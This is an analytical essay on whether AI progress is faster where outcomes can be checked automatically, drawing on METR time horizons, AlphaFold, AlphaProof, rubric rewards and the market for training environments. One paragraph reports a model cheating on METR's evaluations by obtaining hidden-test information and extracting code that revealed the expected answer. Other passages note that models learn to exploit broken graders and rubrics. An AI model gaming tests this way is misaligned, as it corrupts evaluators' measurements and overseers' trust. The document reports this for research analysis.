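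Most of the human times in METR's revised suite of early 2026 are estimates, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

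These errors seem to affect the horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the doubling time.

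The update also included judgment tasks, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Press reports said that none of the designs was useful, which is consistent with these ratings only if a design could clear the bar without being one that METR would adopt. By METR's ratings, models improved noticeably at evaluation design in a year.

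METR (2026) also used both a judgment task and a checkable one when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. The judgment task used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The checkable task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time determines the result of the contest, but the quality of an argument is a matter of opinion, and raters may disagree.

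The November results show that models are weaker at some judgment tasks than at long programming tasks, but not that they are improving more slowly at those judgment tasks. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are points on a scale with no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

### The gap in OpenAI's own work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data on how its staff use AI in research. Its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Newsroom America describes that suite as both easier and more verifiable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of verifiability. Real tasks also rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the company's code, so a model may fail because it lacks context, even when there is a good test of the result.

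The investor and writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Faisal summarises the result as an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google's. Naam's estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI's model and 41 times as long for Google's. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons.

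An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, which Naam discusses as an objection. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because the request is confused or necessary information is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With *β* at 1, that cuts its 80% horizon by three quarters, but its 50% horizon by only about 30%. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the model can't reach 80% at any length. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

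Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This finding is more relevant to the claim because it concerns growth. But it covers only four months, and employees choose the tasks. If they assign harder tasks as they come to trust the models, success rates can stay flat while the models improve.

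### A field can lag and still grow as fast

A gap in time horizons between two fields can mean that one started later or that one is growing more slowly. If both have the same doubling time *D*, and the leading field's horizon is *r* times as long, the other field is behind by

*D* × log₂ *r*

If the horizons in two fields both double every 3.6 months and one is 32 times shorter, the field with the shorter horizon stays 18 months behind. But the 32-fold gap grows to about 100-fold within a year if the shorter horizon doubles only every 7.2 months.

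In 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to compare fields such as competition mathematics, science questions and operating a computer through its screen. It found that horizons followed similar exponential trends in other domains but differed greatly in length. Models could handle much longer tasks in mathematics and software than in operating a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

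This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, that fields that lag must also be improving slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether checkability affects progress, because nearly all those benchmarks had answers or outcomes that a program could mark, so the comparison was mostly between checkable fields.

METR's original study provides slightly more relevant evidence because it rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resembled real work with unclear goals or changing circumstances. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

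Comparing doubling times can also mislead, because doubling a horizon may be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A lagging field could appear to grow faster than the leader just because its horizon was in the 2-to-30-minute range.

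The problem is worse with ordinary test scores. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point always stands for the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, we can tell that models got better at both algebra and essay writing, but it is hard to tell which skill improved faster.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Epoch AI's benchmark contains research-level mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. This 14-month rise is the steepest on a hard checkable test in the period.

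A rough calculation turns this into a growth rate. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, a 770-fold increase. If all the problems would take a person equally long, METR's curve converts that increase into growth in the time horizon. The horizon would have doubled every six weeks if *β* is 1, or about every three months if *β* is 2, which is not much faster than METR's figure for software. The same scores can therefore mean exceptionally fast or nearly ordinary progress, depending on how similar the problems are in difficulty, because very similar problems will seem to be solved all at once.

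Also, no hard-to-check benchmark has both problems as difficult for experts as FrontierMath's and a score that people trust as much. Comparing the steepest curve in mathematics with two judgment tasks exaggerates the difference.

### The dispute between Anthropic and Toby Ord

In June 2026 Anthropic presented easy-to-check and harder-to-check skills as improving together. Toby Ord replied that the harder-to-check skills improve less and may level off at a lower point.

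Both can be right about the same data, because a field with a lower ceiling looks at first like one that is slightly behind. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = *A* × *x* / (1 + *x*), where *x* = 2^(*m*/4)

Here *A* is the ceiling and *m* is the number of months before (negative) or after (positive) the curve's midpoint, so *x* doubles every four months. Early on *x* is small and the score is close to *A* × *x*. Lowering the ceiling from 90% to 60% then has the same effect as delaying the whole curve by 4 × log₂ 1.5 months, or about ten weeks. The table compares three imaginary fields:

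| Months from the midpoint | Checkable field, ceiling 90% | Less checkable field, same ceiling but ten weeks behind | Less checkable field, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 0 | 45% | 36% | 30% |
| 12 | 80% | 76% | 53% |
| 24 | 89% | 88% | 59% |

All three fields improve together, as we would expect from Anthropic's account. The last one gains less and levels off lower, as in Ord's account. A year before the midpoint, no realistic test could detect a difference between the last two columns. At the midpoint they differ by six points, and a test would need about 250 independent tasks for that difference to be twice the standard error, but METR's update has only a few judgment tasks.

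Giving several generations of models the same large set of hard-to-check tasks could settle the dispute. Graders would have to apply the same standard each time, without knowing which model or person had produced the work. Experts would have to do the tasks too, because grading errors can make it look as if models have stopped improving. If graders accept only 70% of good answers, a perfect model scores 70%. If experts also score about 70%, the grading is probably what limits the scores. If experts score 90% and several generations of models stay near 60%, Ord's account looks right.

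AI companies have much of the best material for such a study because their staff give models real work every day, but the companies might not publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

### Do gains from checkable tasks carry over?

Training with verifiers could still improve skills that are hard to check. A model that learns to plan, notice mistakes and try another approach while practising mathematics might do the same when it writes a business plan. If all such gains carried over, checkable answers would matter for training, but AI would improve just as fast in fields that lack them.

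The available evidence suggests that gains on work that can be checked automatically carry over only in part to work that is harder to check. The clearest example comes from programming, where the same code can be run against tests and judged on whether it is good enough to merge. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to merge without further work. Its problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and code that was hard to maintain. The projects' tests could not detect these faults, so training on similar tests would have done little to remove them.

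That model is now old, and the experiment was small. It is still informative because both scores are for the same work, so differences in subject, difficulty or training data cannot explain the gap.

Broader measures are consistent with this. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. It found no acceleration on the remaining measure, WeirdML V2, but this is poor evidence either way. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

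MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) contrasted METR's evidence of rapid surges with findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A freelance project has to work and also satisfy a client, so we would expect this contrast if gains on checkable tasks carry over poorly to other work. But the projects also differ from METR's tasks in subject, tools and the kinds of files involved, which could also explain the contrast.

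Opus 5.5's result suggests that some gains from reinforcement learning with verifiers carry over to other tasks. Models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" on designing evaluations, which has no automatic checker, and this would be surprising if nothing carried over. But the improvement may have other causes. Anthropic could have improved pretraining, bought examples of expert work or trained the model on scores from people and other models.

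To separate these causes, researchers would need two copies of one base model. They could train the first on mathematics and code with verifiers, and use the same amount of compute to continue pretraining the second. Experts could then compare the two on hard-to-check work without knowing which was which. Comparing released models can't separate the causes, because companies change many things between releases.

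### What else could explain the gap?

Benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark, a selection bias that Naam sees even within computer science. If models improve at negotiating or managing people and nobody has a good test for it, the improvement won't appear on any chart. This weakens the evidence that AI improves faster in checkable fields. But the lack of a benchmark can also cause a field to fall behind, because developers get less feedback.

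Noise in human scoring is a more serious problem, because it can make equal progress look unequal. If graders accept 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a model whose true success rate rises from 20% to 70% will have its score rise only from 38% to 58%. The 50-point gain looks like a 20-point gain. An automatic checker that made no mistakes would show all 50 points.

METR reduces this problem by also giving some judgment tasks to people. Random errors by the graders lower everyone's scores, so they can't explain why models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But a bias shared by the graders and the human test-takers could explain it. If the two groups have similar educations, their tastes may agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

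Automatic scores have errors too, and these can exaggerate AI progress in checkable fields. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In some tasks the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. If testers miss such cheating, some of the measured progress in programming isn't real.

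Commercial attention, the "labs care" half of Karpathy's account, is harder to separate from checkability. It could explain faster progress instead of feedback, but companies may also invest in a field because training works there, in which case the extra money results from good feedback.

AI research is a useful test because AI companies have strong reasons to want models that are good at it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's suite. A lack of interest from the company can't explain that gap, but difficulty and missing context could.

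Growth in compute could also explain the faster progress. *METR Time Horizons* suggested in early 2026 that horizons were growing faster because companies were devoting a rapidly rising share of their compute to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was already large. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet. If compute is driving the growth, a verifier matters because it gives companies a productive way to use that compute, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart while compute use keeps growing.

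However, more compute and good verifiers have not always brought sudden jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, a substantial change but much smaller than those arguments suggested.

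Programming and mathematics also have more useful data than most fields, including public code, textbooks and problems with known answers. This is evidence against crediting their progress to feedback alone, but it fits the broader claim that feedback and data both drive progress. The two are also linked, since some of the data exists only because verifiers can filter what models write. To find out how much each contributes, we need to study fields that have good feedback but little data, or the reverse.

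## What happens when a field has good feedback but little data, or the reverse?

The table sorts several tasks by how good their feedback is and how much data already exists for them:

| | Much existing data | Little existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | Protein structures, weather | Go and chess, formal proof |
| Weak, slow or expensive feedback | Literary writing, legal argument | RNA structures, proteins that change shape, robots doing varied physical work |

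"Existing data" means material that people or instruments had produced before any model began to generate its own.

### Protein structures and storms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the sequence of a chain easily, but finding its shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 they had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, which are stored in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years on shapes that experimenters have not yet made public, so entrants can't have trained on the answers. Independent assessors compare each prediction with the experimental result.

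DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold would have had little to learn from without the archive of protein structures, but the other entrants could use the archive too, and they took the same test. AlphaFold's lead over them is therefore evidence that its algorithms also mattered. DeepMind had redesigned its network around the problem. One part compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, and another works on amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between them have to be geometrically possible.

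AlphaFold also produced some of its own training data. DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures. The new examples had no experimental verification. The method still improved accuracy considerably, probably because the network's confidence was a fairly good guide to its true accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76.

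CASP added RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, in 2022, which allows a comparison between two problems with the same form of test but different amounts of data. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review the 2024 round in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. For most single proteins, the best predictions matched experiments to about within experimental error. For RNA, nearly all predictions were poor unless somebody had already solved a similar structure, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

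Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA structure prediction lags behind protein structure prediction probably because few RNA structures are known, though RNA may also be harder to predict for physical reasons. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The comparison with proteins is imperfect because protein researchers had already been through 13 rounds of CASP before AlphaFold 2's success, while RNA researchers were only in their second. A separate series of RNA challenges makes up for some of that difference.

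Weather forecasters have decades of records, and they can check a forecast for any day in those records against the weather that occurred. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to PreventionWeb. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were as good as those leading models made at least a day closer to the event. The research abstract, reproduced by Human Progress, compares this gain to that of the previous decade.

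New storms then test the model within days. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the model had predicted that year's storm tracks better than every other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

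Five thousand storms is a small dataset for machine learning. The model also learns from the far larger record of ordinary weather, so a task can have plentiful data even if few examples match it exactly. But most of those records existed long before the model did, which again suggests that data and feedback were necessary but not sufficient.

### Go, chess and formal proof

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned Go and chess without any human games. It played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Within hours it had surpassed centuries of human knowledge. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists the conditions that made this possible. The simulator is perfect, because it is the game itself, and it takes little compute to run. Games are short, most have a winner, and a player has only about 35 moves to choose from at a time in chess and about 250 in Go.

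Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, and each result provides the most information when the success rate is one half.

The method works less well when these conditions fail. DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft needed human games to get started. In Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances, a self-play system did badly in games with several people, even in versions without conversation, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Its wins against copies of itself gave precise feedback, but they didn't measure how well it played with people, which was the aim. Meta therefore penalised its own system, Cicero, for straying too far from human behaviour.

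Formal proof has a verifier as strict as the rules of chess. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but people had written little mathematics in it. DeepMind's AlphaProof worked around this shortage, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for each original.
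2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one.
3. Lean checked the result, and training on each verified proof prepared the model for harder problems.

Mistakes in translating problems do little harm as long as proofs are checked strictly. If the translator leaves out a condition and turns a true statement into a false one, AlphaProof can disprove it, and the disproof is still valid practice.

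During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them until it found full solutions. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The systems had advantages over the students, since people translated the problems by hand and some solutions took up to three days.

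Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof relied partly on human data. It started from a pretrained language model, and people had written the million original problems. Lean let DeepMind use these plentiful informal problems to produce formal mathematical data, which was scarce.

By late 2026, the shortage of human-written Lean no longer seemed to hold models back. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. As recently as May, a Meta paper that claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks had been full of errors. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

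Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot that quickly. But the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

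*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warns that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage. A proof checker would not detect a badly organised library, because every proof in it would still pass.

### Writing, law and the value of an idea

Pretraining gives models an enormous amount of fiction, criticism and legal argument to imitate, but no program can determine which of two essays is better. Educating Silicon points out that OpenAI's o1 improved greatly at mathematics and code in 2024 but little or not at all at writing, presumably because OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning to train it on writing. If so, the result shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code didn't help much with writing, but leaves open how much the model could have improved with weak feedback on writing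 itself.

Developers can create such feedback with a rubric, which breaks a vague judgment into smaller ones. An expert lists criteria and gives each a weight, another model marks which ones an answer meets, and the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *c*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For a legal brief, the criteria might be citing the controlling case (weight 3), stating the facts correctly (3), answering the other side's best argument (2) and keeping to the page limit (1). A brief that fails only the third scores 7/9, or 0.78.

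A rubric gives the model a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Some of the criteria are easy to verify, but the most important one may be the hardest. A brief can discuss the other side's argument without answering it well, and a model trained against the rubric will learn to produce whatever the grader accepts as an answer.

A judge can also simply choose between drafts. Judging is usually easier than writing, and Educating Silicon cites evidence that a language model can judge the output of a somewhat stronger one. The developer generates many drafts, keeps the best and trains on them. How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's scores and true quality. If both follow bell curves, the chosen draft beats the average one by

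*ρ* × *E*(*n*) standard deviations

where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. With 16 drafts, *E* is 1.77. A perfect judge therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.88. The weaker judge would need about 3,000 drafts to match the perfect one. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need hundreds of millions.

So a mediocre judge is useful, but extra computing power quickly stops making up for its faults. The formula is also optimistic because it keeps *ρ* fixed. Training on the chosen drafts makes later drafts share the features the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Educating Silicon expects the method to go reasonably far before the model's judgments of quality diverge from people's. How far is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between legal briefs and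 novels.

Even in mathematics, feedback on a proof comes much sooner than feedback on a concept. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* discusses the proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved it first, and a reader could check his argument. Évariste Galois reached the result through ideas that grew into group theory, which later became important in physics and cryptography. The academy rejected his papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of his ideas. Both men drew on the same earlier work by Lagrange, so they had similar material to work from.

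### Flexible molecules and working robots

Many proteins switch between several shapes, but experimenters have recorded the full set of shapes for few of them. In the 2024 round of CASP, only ten targets had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, and only one included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

Checking the predictions is uncertain too. A predicted shape that matches none of the recorded ones may be wrong, or it may be a real shape that no experiment has observed yet. For one flexible stretch of protein, entrants submitted 35 sets of predictions, which the assessors compared with two kinds of measurement. No set came close to matching both, and those that best fit the first kind did not rank highly on the second. A developer who trained a model against only one kind might improve its match to that measurement without making its predicted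 shapes more accurate.

Robots are slow to practice physical tasks, but slowness alone is not a decisive obstacle. Suppose one attempt at a household task takes two minutes, including the time to put everything back. A robot working day and night would make 720 attempts a day, so it would need about 20 years to match the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. A hundred robots would need less than eleven weeks. It is harder to provide thousands of different kitchens, along with something to reset each one and judge the result. Simulators avoid this, but a robot can learn habits that work only in the simulator.

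Some recent results don't fit the table neatly. *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026) describes RNAbpFlow, a Virginia Tech model that predicts RNA structures without the large databases of related sequences that most methods use. In a blind test, it got 12 of 14 structures right, while AlphaFold 3 got 8. If this holds up, a better method can make up for some missing data. With only 14 structures, though, the difference could be luck, and methods that use the databases still have some advantage on larger RNA molecules.

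*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. These agents are highly capable programmers, so the results suggest that general ability does not easily replace data or a verifier.

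### When can one replace the other?

A verifier can turn computing power into data if the model succeeds at least occasionally, new problems are easy to produce, and the verifier can mark solutions without an answer key. Go and Lean meet all three conditions. RNA doesn't, because only an experiment can show how a sequence folds, even though a computer can generate a million new sequences in moments. CASP's scoring is accurate, but it needs a known structure for every question. Any field that relies on an answer key in this way will be short of feedback when it is short of data.

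Where known answers are missing, a model can train on its own most confident predictions, as AlphaFold did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest trying the same with RNA, though they note obvious risks. AlphaFold could already predict many protein structures accurately when it began learning from its own output. An RNA model that is usually wrong would produce few good predictions to train on, and its confidence estimates would have to identify them very reliably.

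A model's confidence estimates can also help on a single problem. For proteins in the 2024 contest, choosing by AlphaFold 2's estimates usually gave a structure close to the best of about 8,000 candidates. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team placed first in several categories of the 2026 round with a system that runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from their results.

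Another solution is to collect the missing data. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules in five years, or about 270 a day, which drug designers need. Deep learning already predicts such structures much better than one popular older method, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

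Data can also partly replace feedback. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter. One interviewee explained that imitation is more practical than reinforcement learning when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. Imitation needs only one good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. But a model that only imitates cannot discover that another approach works better than the one in its examples.

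### The supply of training environments

Outside mathematics, someone usually has to build the verifier. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments, and says a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. One person Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned around $300,000 for a better replica of a complex product such as Slack. Several interviewees said a single task costs roughly $200 to $2,000.

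Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a task takes about $2,400 of computing power, which is more than the task itself costs. The estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells environments. If it is right, buying cheap tasks can cost more overall. Suppose half of the $200 tasks have a broken grader, compared with 5% of the $2,000 tasks. Including compute, each usable task then costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier and about $4,600 from the expensive one. A broken grader may also teach the model to cheat.

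Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so some developers check by having a person solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so developers constantly need new tasks.

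Models can write environments themselves, and *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system that does so for about $4 each. On the assumptions above, environments at that price would beat the $2,000 tasks if slightly more than half worked. So the main expense is now finding out which ones work, which is again a problem of verification.

The interviewees agreed that quality is the bottleneck. Tasks have to be hard for models to cheat on, and that takes many rounds of testing. One founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. The two figures come from different companies, but they suggest that environments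 cost much less than compute. Environments are still as important, because a company can't make up for a shortage of good tasks by buying more chips.

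## Do hard problems need creativity that feedback cannot supply?

Some mathematicians and philosophers doubt that anyone could build an environment where AI could practice inventing new branches of mathematics. Nobody sells one now, although companies can buy thousands of coding tasks. These skeptics think the greatest advances come from new concepts and new questions, which no training signal rewards, so they expect better feedback to help AI only with problems that people have already posed.

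### The case for insight

Before a statement can be proved, someone has to choose it, and Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that this choice can be half the work or more. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe, so a machine that settled one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by trying them all. Ord also argues that if a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one.

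Ord values new fields even more, because they let people ask questions they could not state before. Someone could have explained the key ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet those ideas took another two thousand years to appear. Greek geometers could already check proofs, so a lack of checking doesn't obviously explain the delay.

*The fall of the theorem economy* gives an example from Bessis's own research. Stating one theorem exactly and proving it were both straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

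*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration signed in September 2026 by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They call problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy used to work because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. The medallists warn that ideas conceived by AI will not become part of mathematics unless people develop them and pass them on, but they don't say that AI cannot have ideas.

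Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that creative people search well because their understanding rules out most of the bad options in advance. AI systems, they say, can often recognise a good solution but produce mediocre ones from scratch. Adding an external checker helps, but then the understanding comes from whoever built the checker.

They also draw on the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who argues that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. If Stanley is right, scoring steps by their closeness to the goal will mark the necessary ones as failures, which is worse than not scoring them.

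### Proposal and selection

The standard reply predates language models. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that discovery resembles natural selection. It needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. "Blind" means that the thinker cannot know beforehand which variation will work, not that the variations are random.

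Campbell also answered the point about understanding, arguing that people acquired the shortcuts they use to avoid most bad options through earlier rounds of trial and selection. Reinforcement learning fits this description closely, since each round of scoring improves the next round of proposals.

Johannes Kepler's work on the planets shows both halves of the process, proposing ideas and testing them against data. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in *Terence Tao* that Kepler first believed the five Platonic solids determined the spacing of the orbits. Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times as precise as any before them, showed that this was off by about 10%. Kepler spent years on other ideas before finding that the orbits are ellipses. Without Brahe's data, he would have had no way to tell that ellipses fit better than the Platonic solids.

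Some kinds of creativity suit this process better than others. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things that were previously impossible.

A fixed checker can select among combinations and among discoveries within a set of rules, but if somebody changes the rules, it may no longer measure the right thing. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a new definition, but not that the definition was worth making.

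Ord's argument about the number of possible questions is weaker than it looks, because there are also far too many possible proofs to list. Models still find proofs because training has made promising steps more likely than hopeless ones. But questions lack a comparable training signal, as Ord also points out.

### What a search costs

Suppose each independent attempt produces a useful idea with probability *e*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and setting this to 95% gives

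*n* ≈ ln 20 / *e* ≈ 3/*e*

An idea that turns up once in a hundred attempts therefore takes about 300 attempts to find with 95% confidence.

Hard problems usually need several ideas in a row. If a solution takes three steps, each with probability *e*, and a checker looks only at the finished product, an attempt succeeds with probability *e*³. If the checker can also confirm each step, the searcher can keep a correct first step and work on the second. The expected number of attempts is then 1/*e*³ in the first case and 3/*e* in the second:

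| Probability of each step | Only the end checked | Each step checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 15 |

Each attempt in the middle column covers all three steps, so the true difference in work is up to three times larger than the table shows. For a 95% chance of success at *e* = 0.01, the figures are about 3 million and 630 attempts.

Insight raises *e*, and it helps most where feedback is poorest. In the table, raising *e* from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the search needed by a factor of 125 when only the final result is checked, but by only a factor of five when each step is checked. This fits the common impression that brilliance matters more in founding a field than in working within it.

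Step-by-step feedback can make even very rare ideas practical to find. If an idea takes three steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being found, finding it takes about 10¹⁸ attempts when only the final result is checked. When each step is checked, it takes about 3 million, which is fewer than DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

The intermediate checks can be imperfect. Suppose they accept every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, and that continuing from a wrong step never succeeds. At *e* = 0.01, about half of the accepted steps are wrong, so only one chain in eight is entirely correct. With a reliable final check, the search still takes only about 1,200 attempts. But if an intermediate check always rejects the correct step, as Stanley fears, the search cannot succeed.

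Training on successes also raises *e*, which moves the searcher down the table for the next problem. Defenders of the insight argument must then argue either that *e* starts at zero for truly new ideas or that nobody can check the steps.

### The theorems of 2026

An open conjecture is a good test of whether machines can be original, because its solution can be checked but there is no answer to copy.

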